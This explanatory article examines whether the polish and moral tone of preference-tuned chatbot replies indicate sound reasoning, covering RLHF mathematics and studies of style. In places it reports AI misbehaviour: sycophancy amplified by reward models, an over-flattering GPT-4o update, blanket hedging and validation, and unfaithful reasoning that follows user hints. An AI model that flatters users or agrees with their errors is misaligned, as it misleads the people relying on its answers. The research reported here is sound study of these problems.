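# Does the style of a preference-tuned model's reply indicate how well it reasons?

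## What preference tuning, style and reasoning quality mean

Preference tuning trains a language model on judgments about which of its replies is better. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use it, along with other methods, to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers people. It changes how the assistant sounds as well as what it does. A typical tuned reply is confident and orderly, treats both sides fairly, and takes a serious moral tone on ethical subjects. People tend to see those qualities in a human writer as signs of careful thought. Whether they indicate the same thing in a tuned model is disputed. "Style" and "reasoning" also each cover several things that need separate tests.

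### From a judgment to a tuned model

Tuning starts from a base model, which has only been trained to predict the next piece of text. A base model might follow the question "What is the capital of France?" with a question about Germany (an example from Lambert's 2026 textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers first train it on example conversations until it answers questions instead of extending them. The preference step comes next, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

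For example, a prompt might ask whether a price is back where it started after a shop raises it by 20 percent and later cuts the new price by 20 percent. The model writes two replies, which differ because it picks each word partly at random from the ones it rates as probable. Reply A praises the question, explains under two bold headings that a percentage depends on what it is a percentage of, and concludes that the price is now 4 percent lower. Reply B reads, in full, "No, it's 4 percent lower: 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96." A person, called the annotator, then picks the better reply, say A. The simplest record of this judgment contains the prompt, the two replies and the winner, but not the annotator's reason.

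Developers collect thousands of these records and fit a reward model to them. This is usually a language model with an extra final layer that turns a prompt and a reply into a single number, the score r. The fitting relies on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which links scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If reply A scores 2.0 and reply B scores 1.0, the gap is 1 and the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is about 0.73. A gap of 2 gives 0.88, and equal scores give 0.5. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73. Fitting means adjusting the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices annotators made. The penalty for each record is the negative logarithm of that probability. In the first example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator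 chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B, so an unexpected choice changes the scores more than an expected one.

Each reply gets a single score for its overall quality. Reply A may have scored 2.0 because it was correct, easy to follow or flattering to the person who asked, and the score would be the same in each case.

In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable. The reward model only approximates human judgment, so a language model trained only to raise its scores will produce replies that score well but serve people badly. Developers therefore add a penalty that grows as the tuned model drifts from its starting behavior. The optimization pressure, β, is the balance between the reward and the penalty. A larger β means that tuning moves the model further toward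 high scores. Lambert, like much of the literature, instead uses β for the strength of the penalty, so a larger β there means weaker optimization pressure. Lambert reports that OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the standard recipe, used 33,000 prompts for its reward model and 31,000 for the final step.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a variant that skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the recorded pairs. In a second variant, AI-generated feedback, another language model replaces the annotator and is called an automated judge. A third variant, verifiable rewards, doesn't use preferences. The training score comes from checking the result, for example with a unit test for code or a proof checker for mathematics. Developers often combine these methods. The final stage of training for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, mixed verifiable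 rewards with preference-based reward models. In such a system, a reply's polish and its correctness may come mostly from different kinds of training.

### Style and moral register

Style means the features of a reply that can change while its claims and argument stay the same. *CoCoNUTS* (2025), a study of how to detect AI-written peer reviews, uses a similar definition, which includes word choice and sentence length as well as larger features such as the order of arguments and the use of logical transitions. Most of the research on chatbots concerns eight features, which the table illustrates with invented replies to the price question.

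| Feature | A reply with more of it |
|---|---|
| Length | The same answer, with the question restated first and a summary after |
| Layout | Headings, bold type, numbered steps |
| Confidence | "It is unquestionably lower." |
| Hedging | "I may be wrong, but I think it's lower." |
| Jargon | "The multiplicative factors compose to 0.96." |
| Warmth | "This one trips up a lot of people, so don't worry." |
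| Agreement | "You were right to be suspicious." |
| Moral vocabulary | "Fairness to customers demands transparency here." |

Stylistic features are harder to separate from content than the definition suggests. "I may be wrong" is a matter of tone, but it also makes a claim about how likely the answer is to be right. Agreement becomes sycophancy when it goes beyond what the facts support, which changes the content too. Even careful researchers have trouble isolating a single feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates length with two replies about the benefits of exercise. The longer one adds a recommendation of at least 30 minutes daily and a remark about cortisol, and it softens "improves" to "may experience enhanced", so the two replies also differ in content, jargon and hedging.

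In linguistics, a register is the variety of language that suits a situation, so people speak differently in a courtroom than in a kitchen. The moral register is the vocabulary and stance of moral seriousness. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe model replies that invoke human dignity, social contracts and universal rights, and they distinguish this language from the reasoning it seems to express. The register includes more than vocabulary. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) measured 101 features of moral arguments, including layout, sentence structure, connectives such as "because" and "thus", and verbs of obligation such as "must".

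Moral words are hard for any definition of style to classify because they can be part of the argument. Suppose a parent asks about reading a teenager's diary. "Don't, she'll stop trusting you" and "Don't, it would violate her dignity" recommend the same thing for different reasons, and "dignity" is a premise in the second. If a reply argued entirely from lost trust and then closed with a sentence on dignity, the word would be only a matter of style. A rough test is whether the argument still works without the word.

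### Three parts of reasoning quality

Good reasoning has three parts: the answer is right, the argument for it is sound, and the stated reasons are the ones that produced it. The last of these is faithfulness. Three more invented replies to the price question show them coming apart:

- "Lower, because shops always round down after a sale." The answer is right and the argument is worthless.
- "The same, because plus 20 and minus 20 cancel out." The answer and the argument are both wrong. If that thought really did lead the model to its answer, though, the reply is faithful.
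- "Lower, because 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96." This looks perfect. But suppose the user had written "I'm sure it's lower", and the model would have produced equally tidy working for "higher" if the user had leaned that way. Then the answer is right, the argument is sound, and the reply is unfaithful.

In practice, models sometimes give right answers with faulty arguments. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) labelled the answer and the working separately in 237 physics solutions by leading models, and found 24 that had a right answer but an error in the working. Most of those errors did not undermine the main argument, but in two cases the model was right by luck. In one, the model was asked whether a particular resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute. It correctly said down, but its argument was about the amplitude, which is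 a different quantity.

An answer key shows whether the final answer is correct, and a patient expert can usually judge whether the reasoning is valid, although Yeadon and colleagues' two labelling teams, one of physicists and one of language models, agreed on whether a solution contained an error only 79 percent of the time. Faithfulness needs another kind of evidence. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a faithful reply as one in which information passes from the prompt through the written reasoning to the answer. In an unfaithful reply, information passes directly from the prompt to the answer, bypassing the reasoning. Readers cannot tell which happened from the text alone, so an experimenter has to change something, such as the user's hint or a step of the reasoning, and see whether the answer changes.

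In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate faithfulness, how closely an explanation matches the process it describes, from plausibility, how convincing it is to people. They argue that human ratings of explanations can measure only plausibility. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies the process and a determined critic can always find a case where the two differ. Later experiments fit this view. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), models often follow a hint without mentioning it, but their written reasoning tends to be faithful when they need it to reach the answer.

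### Diagnostic value

The diagnostic value of a feature is how much seeing it should change a reader's estimate of the probability that a reply is correct. Suppose a model gives 100 replies, of which 60 are right, and that 80 percent of the right replies and 60 percent of the wrong ones are polished. That makes 72 polished replies, 48 right and 24 wrong, so seeing polish should raise the reader's estimate from 60 percent to about 67 percent. Of the 28 plain replies, 12 are right, so seeing a plain reply should lower the estimate to about 43 percent.

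Bayes' rule gives the same result using odds. The odds that a reply is right start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. Since 80 percent of right replies and 60 percent of wrong ones are polished, seeing polish multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.6, which raises them to 2. The diagnostic value of polish depends only on that ratio. If 80 percent of the wrong replies were polished too, the ratio would be 1 and polish would carry no information about whether a reply is right.

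A feature's diagnostic value is easy to confuse with how much readers rely on it. Psychologists separate the two with Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which a judge infers something hidden from imperfect cues. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) summarises a cue's validity as how strongly it relates to the hidden thing, and its utilisation as the weight the judge gives it. Diagnostic value concerns validity. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, apply the model to chatbot readers, who cannot observe a quality such as informativeness directly and so infer it from what they can see in a reply. An experiment in which readers favor bulleted lists measures utilisation and does not test whether replies with lists are more likely to be correct.

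A feature can also be diagnostic without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that "explains" its answers by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. People who trust the nicer-looking explanations would make better decisions but learn nothing about how the system works.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

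**Do more polished models reason better?** Answering this requires comparing averages across many models. A positive answer would not be very surprising, since a developer with more money and skill may well improve both a model's style and its mathematical ability.

Someone using a single chatbot needs to know whether its more polished replies are more often right, and a comparison between models cannot show this. In a hypothetical example, one model polishes 90 of its 100 replies and is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not the reply is polished. Another polishes 30 of its 100 and is right 50 percent of the time, again regardless of polish. Across all 200 replies, the polished ones are right 72.5 percent of the time and the plain ones about 54 percent, only because the more accurate model polishes more of its replies. In real data, too, a correlation across groups can disappear within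 each group. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), a study of models working in many languages, reports that a model's confidence and its reliance on its written reasoning have a correlation of −0.97 across languages but −0.01 within a language.

The difficulty of the questions can mislead in the same way. Models tend to reason longer and make more mistakes on hard problems, so length looks like a sign of error even if it does no harm on any given problem. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) addresses this by comparing 16 chains of reasoning generated for each question.

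**Does rewriting a reply change how people or machines judge it?** Researchers can test this with a counterfactual pair, two versions of one reply that differ, as far as possible, in a single stylistic feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite a reply to add a feature such as jargon, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions so that any side effects of rewriting would affect both. If the pair is well made, both versions are equally correct, and a judge who prefers one is responding to style. That preference isn't necessarily foolish, because outside the experiment the feature may well accompany better answers, a link that the pair removes by design.

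**Does tuning change style and reasoning together?** Answering this requires comparing the same model before and after tuning. According to the "superficial alignment hypothesis" from the 2023 paper *LIMA*, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and ability before tuning, which then mostly teaches it a format for talking to users. Lambert rejects this as a general account, pointing out that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can raise a base model's scores across a range of reasoning tests. The effect depends on the kind of tuning and on what it rewards. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues rewarded a model for the quality of its moral arguments, its register changed but its moral judgment did not improve. Even when tuning makes a model more polished and more accurate overall, its polished replies may be no more likely to be right than its plain ones.

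## What tuning does to tone and moral language

Lambert's textbook prints two answers to the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" Both come from Tülu 3, a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's Llama 3.1. The first answer is from a model fine-tuned only on example conversations, and the second is from the same model after preference tuning with DPO.

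The first answer is about 290 words of plain prose in four paragraphs. It defines the term, explains why a reward is hard to specify by hand, and ends with one sentence on difficulties and another on uses. The second answer is about 550 words, although the developers had used a length-controlled version of DPO. It has a numbered list of five points with bold labels, four bullets under "Applications", four numbered points under "Challenges", and a closing paragraph on current research. Lambert says the two answers contain similar information and that preference tuning added structure, formatting and length. Lambert's explanation is that many people like longer answers, which can feel more thorough to someone reading quickly, and that tuning fits the model to the average annotator.

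The second answer adds some substance by explaining that the system compares pairs of actions and infers a reward function from the comparisons, which is the core of the method. The first answer only lists "preferences between actions" among several kinds of feedback. But the second answer's explanation is fourth in a list of five, and its bold label gives it no more emphasis than the other items.

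The two models differ only in the last training step, so this contrast isolates preference tuning better than most evidence on style. But it comes from a single prompt, and two replies from the same model can differ by chance.

### Grammar and vocabulary

Larger studies have less of that control. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts, ranging from academic articles to podcasts and television scripts. They gave the first passage to six models, asked for 500 more words in the same style, and compared the results with the human-written second passage. After removing refusals and unusable replies, they had 8,290 texts, in which they counted 66 grammatical and rhetorical features from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber.

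The tuned models wrote present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", two to five times as often as people did. They used nominalizations, nouns made from verbs or adjectives ("destruction", "robustness"), at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate. Both features are typical of dense, informational prose, and the models wrote this way even when asked to continue informal speech. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as the human writers and "tapestry" 155 times as often. "Tapestry" appeared in 23 percent of its passages. The base versions of Llama 3 stayed much closer to human rates.

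The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 Instruct had broadly the same stylistic habits as the 8-billion-parameter version, though the larger model does better on benchmarks. Within this family, then, style did not indicate which model was more capable.

The gap between the base and Instruct versions shows that much of the style arrives after pretraining. Meta's Instruct models went through both example-based fine-tuning and preference tuning, so we can't tell from this gap which step is responsible.

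In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) ran a similar test on 16 models in English and Czech. In English, a base model, Llama 3.1, again came closest to the human writers. Its continuations differed from the human ones about as much as the second part of a human text differs from the first. In Czech, no model did nearly as well, and most of the base models could not produce coherent text.

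Milička and colleagues also found that the system prompt, the standing instructions developers usually put ahead of the user's message, can change a model's style greatly without any further training. When they replaced a short system prompt with the long one that ChatGPT used in November 2023, GPT-3.5's style became closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own style with the short prompt. Any study of a finished chatbot may therefore measure the system prompt's effect along with that of tuning.

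Newer models also tend to be less specific. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared opening paragraphs that models wrote for New York Times stories, given the headline and the first three words. Tuned models from 2024 and later used a narrower range of grammar and word types than base models from 2023. They also used more modifiers and coordinated nouns, and fewer names, dates and measurements. Gude and colleagues suggest that the newer models write cautiously to avoid factual errors. If so, this caution also leaves readers with fewer claims to check. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, because the newer models were also mostly larger, had different training data, and were told to write as a professional journalist.

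Some stylistic habits change quickly. An August 2026 analysis in The Economist, quoted by Gruber (2026), found that Claude was the only current chatbot that used more em-dashes than human writers, while ChatGPT used markedly fewer. The models now stand out for long sentences with few commas and semicolons. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested seven tuned models in five registers and found that none matched the human mix of linguistic features, even when given up to three human samples to imitate.

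### Which training step changes the style

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) tries to trace particular words to preference tuning. Juzek and Ward gave the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 to the base and Instruct versions of a small Llama 3.2 model and compared the continuations. The base version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words and "underscore" 4.3 times, while the Instruct version used them 51.4 and 124.9 times. The Instruct version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and 813 of those were also more frequent in its continuations than in the human-written abstracts.

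Juzek and Ward considered preference tuning the most plausible cause of word overuse, partly because nobody had shown that example-based fine-tuning leads to it. Later evidence weakens that reasoning. Some developers of open models release a copy of the model after each training step, so researchers can compare the steps. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes a method for removing a component of AI-sounding style from a model and then measuring how much less often an AI-text detector flags its writing. For the Tülu model that had learned only from examples, detection fell by 51 percentage points for college essays, 56 for fiction and 59 for scientific abstracts. Much of the recognizable style was therefore present before preference tuning began, though later steps added to it in some genres, especially news.

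Which step has the larger effect can also depend on the size of the model. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) uses a measure called the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next words a model has at each point in a story. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, another open model, example-based fine-tuning reduced the branching factor by 42.3 percent and DPO reduced it by 20.5 percent. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO reduced it more, by 25.6 percent compared with 14.9 percent for example-based fine-tuning.

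*Value Drifts* (2025) reports that in experiments with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, fine-tuning on examples generally established the values a model expresses, and later preference tuning rarely changed them. A morally serious tone could therefore come mainly from those examples.

But developers often generate the examples with an older chatbot that has already been preference-tuned, and Milička and colleagues caution that even recent base models may have been trained on other models' output. From its examples, a new model can therefore pick up a style that originated in another company's preference data.

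A second experiment by Juzek and Ward tested more directly whether human preferences could produce the overused words. They generated many abstracts from the same sets of keywords, removed those with "delve" and other notorious AI words, and selected 30 pairs of nearly equal length. In each pair, one abstract contained many of the words the Instruct model favored and the other contained few. They chose 400 participants from Africa and Southeast Asia because technology companies often recruit annotators in the Global South.

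After Juzek and Ward excluded careless raters, 4,039 judgments remained, and in these, raters chose the abstract with more of the favored words 52.4 percent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that is a score difference of only about 0.1. Juzek and Ward argue that training on many such judgments can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. The experiment supports that mechanism but does not show how much of Llama's vocabulary it explains. Neither abstract in a pair was a rewrite of the other, so differences in content may also have affected some choices.

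### Changes to people's own arguments

Changes in wording can come with changes in argument. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o mini. The proportion of essays that took a neutral position was 68.9 percent higher among heavy users of the model than among people without access. Heavy users also found their essays less creative and less like their own voice than people without access did, but were about as satisfied with them.

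Self-selection may explain part of this result despite the random assignment, because participants with access chose how much to use the model. People without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them.

A second experiment avoids that problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed, each with comments from an expert and a revision by the student. They asked GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to revise the same drafts using the same comments. The students usually changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5 percent. The models cut pronouns by 40 to 60 percent and increased adjectives by 57 to 90 percent. They also used more positive words, more negative words and more words that a standard text-analysis program counts as analytical. When told to make only minimal edits, the models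 still cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent.

One edit shows that a smoother sentence can contain a worse argument. A student had argued that America was "perhaps" not ready for self-driving cars because their advantages did not yet outweigh their "persistent cons". Claude Haiku, instructed to correct only the grammar, wrote that America is not ready because "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is a reason for the opposite conclusion. It also removed "perhaps", so the broken argument sounds more certain than the original.

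This experiment shows how finished chatbots change a text. It can't show whether preference tuning caused the changes, because Abdulhai and colleagues had no base versions of the three models to compare.

### Praise, validation and hedging

Moral language includes more than the appeals to dignity and rights that Kasat and colleagues describe. A chatbot also takes a moral stance when it congratulates someone on a plan or treats a complaint as understandable.

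*What does AI consider praiseworthy?* (Peterson, 2024) studied how six models from mid-2024 replied to statements of intention, such as a user's plan to promote a particular news outlet on social media. GPT-3.5, one of the six, also classified all the replies as praise, criticism or neutral, and a person reviewed unclear cases. On prompts about news outlets, Claude 3 Sonnet gave praise or criticism in 35 percent of its replies and GPT-3.5 in 88 percent. The models tended to favor trustworthy outlets, and trustworthiness affected most models' replies more than the outlet's politics did.

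In another experiment, Peterson built 2,016 prompts from about a hundred everyday actions that people had already rated as right or wrong. The correlation between the models' praise and the human ratings ranged from 0.65 for Llama 3 to 0.81 for GPT-3.5. On average, these models gave more praise, such as "That's great to hear!", to actions that people approve of. This does not show that the models reasoned about the actions, because they could have learned which kinds of plans usually receive congratulations. Peterson presumes that the praise comes mainly from RLHF or similar training but does not test this.

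*Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared four models' advice with the highest-voted suitable comments on 11,565 posts from Reddit's relationship advice forum. The models were relatively small or cheap ones from Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Van Nuenen counted words and phrases from prepared lists, and two people checked the main contrasts on a sample of 50 pairs.

| Measure | Top Reddit comments | Range across the four models |
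|---|---|---|
| Certainty ratio (higher means less hedging) | 0.42 | 0.15 to 0.28 |
| Leave ratio (higher means more advice to leave) | 0.58 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| Therapeutic words per 1,000 tokens | 2.4 | 4.7 to 11.0 |
| Sentiment (higher means more positive) | 0.13 | 0.63 to 0.97 |
| Calls to action for each validating phrase | 5 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

In one post, a woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top comment called this controlling behavior and told her to "start making an exit plan". GPT-4.1 nano replied that it was "completely understandable to feel frustrated and constrained" and suggested an open conversation and couples counseling. The models often identified the same warning signs as the commenters, but they were less likely to recommend acting on them.

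This doesn't make Reddit's advice better. Votes on the forum reward bluntness, and its users may assume that the person asking has money and somewhere to go. Van Nuenen uses the forum as a comparison, not as a standard of good advice.

For a reader, it matters more whether the tone changes with the seriousness of the problem. Van Nuenen argues that it changes very little, citing 153 posts on which at least 70 percent of the comments used language about leaving. The top comments on these posts had a leave ratio of 0.87, against 0.34 to 0.57 for the models. But van Nuenen chose the posts because of the commenters' language, which guarantees a high figure for Reddit. The models' average leave ratio also rose, from about 0.30 across all posts to 0.46 on these. Their advice therefore did respond to the situation, though from a much more cautious starting point.

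The evidence on therapeutic language is stronger. Commenters used a lot of it on some topics and almost none on others, while the models used it throughout. When a user asked about splitting rent with a partner who earned more, a commenter suggested dividing it by income, while a model advised the user to "honor your own boundaries around financial security". Because this tone appears in replies about both rent and abuse, readers can infer little from it about how serious the model judges a problem to be.

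Van Nuenen lists safety training, pretraining data and the broader design of assistants as plausible causes of these patterns, but says the study cannot separate them. An inability to answer without hedging probably does not explain all of the hedging. When van Nuenen asked the models to answer like a commenter on the forum, the gap in hedging fell by 48 percent, and DeepSeek began one reply with "DUMP HER". But the same instruction made the models validate feelings even more, so a prompt could adjust some parts of the tone more easily than others.

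Earlier chatbots could sound more like a lecturer than a therapist. In *Visual Fingerprints for LLM Generation Comparison*, Alnouri, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2026) collected three replies from each of six models to 25 requests for advice. GPT-3.5 tended to give general maxims, such as "It's important to always act with integrity and honesty in all situations." GPT-4.1 spoke more directly to the user's situation and, in one reply, asked the user to consider how it would feel if other people did the same thing. The two models differ in pretraining as well as tuning, so the contrast shows only that a later generation of models need not keep the moralizing tone of an earlier one.

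### Tone as a developer's choice

Some of this tone is deliberate. OpenAI's Model Spec defines how the company wants its models to behave, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). Under the February 2025 version, the assistant should not agree to everything "like a sycophant" and may politely push back when a request goes against the user's best interests. Disagreement in a reply can therefore reflect a written policy as well as an assessment of the user's argument.

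*OpenAI stops ChatGPT from telling people to break up with partners* (2025), a summary of an August 2025 Guardian report, describes OpenAI's ideal reply to "Should I break up with my girlfriend?" as one that gives no definite answer and encourages further thought. There may be good reasons for this policy, since a chatbot hears only one side of a relationship. But if a model has learned to avoid a verdict on every question of this kind, its caution gives the user almost no information about how strong the case for leaving is. The policy can't explain all of van Nuenen's results, because models from three other companies also hedged more than the commenters.

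A written rule does not guarantee the intended tone. In April 2025, about two months after publishing its rule against sycophancy, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering.

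## Why tuning can make polish less informative

Tuning could make polish more common without making it less useful to a reader. If a model's polished replies were right more often than its plain ones before tuning, that might still be true afterwards, depending on what the reward favors and how strongly tuning optimizes for it. The mathematics of tuning makes this dependence precise. It also shows how a model can become both more polished and more accurate while its polish becomes a weaker sign of accuracy.

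### The ideal tuned model

Let x be a prompt, y a reply, and π(y|x) the probability that a model gives that reply. The penalty for drifting from the starting model usually depends on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_base(y|x)) over the tuned model's replies. It is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. For each prompt, the ideal tuned model maximizes

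average of r(x,y) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here π_base is the model just before preference tuning, so it usually isn't a base model in the strict sense. The solution is

π*(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · e^(β·r(x,y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's replies. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The proof starts by taking the logarithm of the formula, which gives r = (1/β)·(log(π*/π_base) + log Z). Substituting this for r turns the quantity to maximize into (1/β)·(log Z − KL(π ‖ π*)). Tuning cannot change log Z, so the quantity is largest when π equals π*, where the KL term reaches its minimum of zero.

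Tuning therefore multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the starting model gives each of the two replies to the price question half the time, and reply A scores 2.0 while the other scores 1.0. At β = 1, the ideal tuned model gives reply A 73 percent of the time, which matches how often the Bradley-Terry model predicts that annotators prefer it. At β = 3, it gives reply A 95 percent of the time. Whenever β is above 1, the tuned model gives reply A more often than annotators preferred it.

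Juzek and Ward argue that a slight preference can become a strong habit, and a simple calculation supports them. At β = 30, an ideal tuned model would turn their raters' 52.4 percent preference for abstracts with more AI-favored words into one of about 95 percent.

The formula is still the standard description of tuning's goal. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) applies it to modern training pipelines in general.

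### Which features become more common

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the formula to work out how tuning changes the features of a model's replies. Let g(x,y) measure a feature, for example 1 for a polished reply and 0 for a plain one. Their paper is about agreement with users' false beliefs, but their theorem holds for any bounded g, so it also applies to polish, hedging and correctness.

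Write E_base for an average over the starting model's replies. By the formula, the average of g in the tuned model is E_base[g·e^(βr)]/Z. Subtracting the starting average, and remembering that Z = E_base[e^(βr)], gives

E_π*[g] − E_base[g] = (E_base[g·e^(βr)] − E_base[g]·E_base[e^(βr)]) / Z = Cov_base(g, e^(βr)) / Z

Since Z is always positive, a feature becomes more common exactly when its covariance with e^(βr) is positive, meaning that replies with more of the feature tend to have higher values of e^(βr). A researcher can therefore predict the direction of the change from the starting model and the reward, without training anything.

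Biologists use an equation of the same form. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) gives the effect of selection on the average of a trait as the covariance between the trait and fitness, divided by mean fitness. In tuning, e^(βr) takes the place of fitness. A trait can spread because it occurs alongside something useful. Similarly, polish can spread under a reward that depends only on correctness if the polished replies to a question are right more often than the others.

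For a feature that a reply either has or lacks, the change simplifies to p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z. Here p is the share of the starting model's replies that have the feature, m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among those replies, and m₀ is the average among the rest. If the starting model almost never agrees with a false belief, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so tuning adds few replies that do unless they score much higher than the rest.

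When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change is approximately β·Cov_base(g, r). Whether a yes-or-no feature becomes more common then depends only on whether replies with it score higher on average than replies without it. At larger β, the exponential gives the highest-scoring replies most of the weight, and a few of them can reverse the direction of the change.

A developer can also use a reward model without further training, by drawing N replies to a prompt and returning the one with the highest score. This is best-of-N sampling. Let U(y) be the share of the starting model's replies that score no higher than y. Provided there are no ties, Shapira and colleagues show that the average of g changes by

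N · Cov_base(g, U^(N−1))

With N = 1, the change is zero. With N = 16, the procedure multiplies the probability of a top-scoring reply by 16, that of a reply at the 90th percentile by 3.3, and that of a median reply by less than 0.001. These factors depend on how the scores rank, not on their size. This formula describes best-of-N exactly, whereas the formula for π* describes an ideal that training only approaches.

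### From raters' preferences to the reward

Tuning amplifies a bias in the reward but doesn't create it. To find where the bias comes from, Shapira and colleagues look at pairs of replies in which only one has the feature. For each pair, they take the log-odds that raters choose the reply with the feature, then average over the pairs. If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model learns them perfectly, this average equals the gap in mean score between replies with and without the feature. The sign of the average then determines whether the feature spreads under weak tuning.

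The average log-odds can differ in sign from the majority preference. In a hypothetical case, 80 percent of polished replies beat a plain reply 70 percent of the time, but the other 20 percent are so overdone that they win only 1 percent of the time. Raters then choose polish in 56 percent of comparisons, but the average log-odds is 0.8 × 0.85 − 0.2 × 4.60 = −0.24, so weak tuning makes polish less common. Stronger tuning, with β above about 0.12, makes polish more common because the weight of an overdone reply cannot fall below zero, while the weight of the other polished replies keeps growing.

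Real raters don't follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that the result still holds if the bias is large enough compared with the reward model's average error. If all the choice probabilities lie between 10 and 90 percent and the reward model is off by 2 percentage points on average, the theorem requires an average log-odds above 0.22, which is about a 55.5 percent preference. Juzek and Ward's 52.4 percent would fall short, so the theorem could not guarantee that the favored words spread, though they still might.

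Raters' independent mistakes tend to cancel as a preference dataset grows, but a bias they share does not, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) note in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They suggest that stressful working conditions could produce such a bias, a hypothesis for which they have no results yet. Lambert describes a simpler example, in which the opening of a reply influences raters' preferences too much. Lambert also considers a bias toward length or formatting easier to detect and reduce than one toward sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues have traced some measured biases in reward models to the models' training data.

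### A test on sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues tested their account on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure."

The researchers generated 128 replies to each prompt, instructing the model to support the user's view in 64 of them and to put accuracy first in the other 64. They scored the replies with three public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the replies written to support the user's view scored higher on average. This share was similar at all three model sizes.

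They then applied best-of-N sampling to a tuned Llama 3 model. Increasing N made the selected reply agree with the user's error more often on prompts where the reward favored agreement, and less often on the others. The covariance theorem already implies this for the replies used to measure the scores, but those came from a different model. The experiment therefore shows that whether the reward favors agreement on a prompt carries over from one model's replies to another's. A version of the Llama model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

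The reward favored correction on most prompts, so these results don't mean that tuning generally teaches models to agree with errors. Deployed systems also often use much larger reward models than these. Shapira and colleagues add that the instruction to support the user may have made those replies more assertive and encouraging, and that they did not control for length or the strength of positive sentiment. Part of the apparent preference for agreement may therefore be a preference for style. If so, the wrong replies scored higher partly because of how they sounded, which would complicate an explanation of sycophancy but would still be an example of tuning making polish less informative.

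### A worked example

The theorem predicts how common polish becomes, but a reader needs to know how often polished replies are right. The invented numbers below illustrate how polish can become more common without polished replies being right more often.

Suppose half of the questions a model receives are easy and half are hard. On easy questions, 90 percent of its replies are right and 80 percent are polished. On hard questions, 30 percent are right and 20 percent are polished. Suppose also that within each kind of question, polish is independent of correctness.

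Given 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, the model gives polished replies to 80 of the easy questions, and 72 of those replies are right. It gives polished replies to 20 of the hard questions, and 6 of those are right. So 78 percent of its polished replies are right, compared with 42 percent of its plain replies and 60 percent of all its replies. Polish is a useful sign here because it usually means the question was easy.

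Now suppose the reward model gives points only for polish, 4 to each polished reply. Let β be 0.69, so each point doubles a reply's weight and 4 points multiply it by 16. The odds that a reply is polished rise from 4:1 to 64:1 (98 percent) on easy questions and from 1:4 to 4:1 (80 percent) on hard ones. Overall accuracy stays at 60 percent because only the style has changed, but a much larger share of the polished replies now answer hard questions, so polished replies are right only 63 percent of the time.

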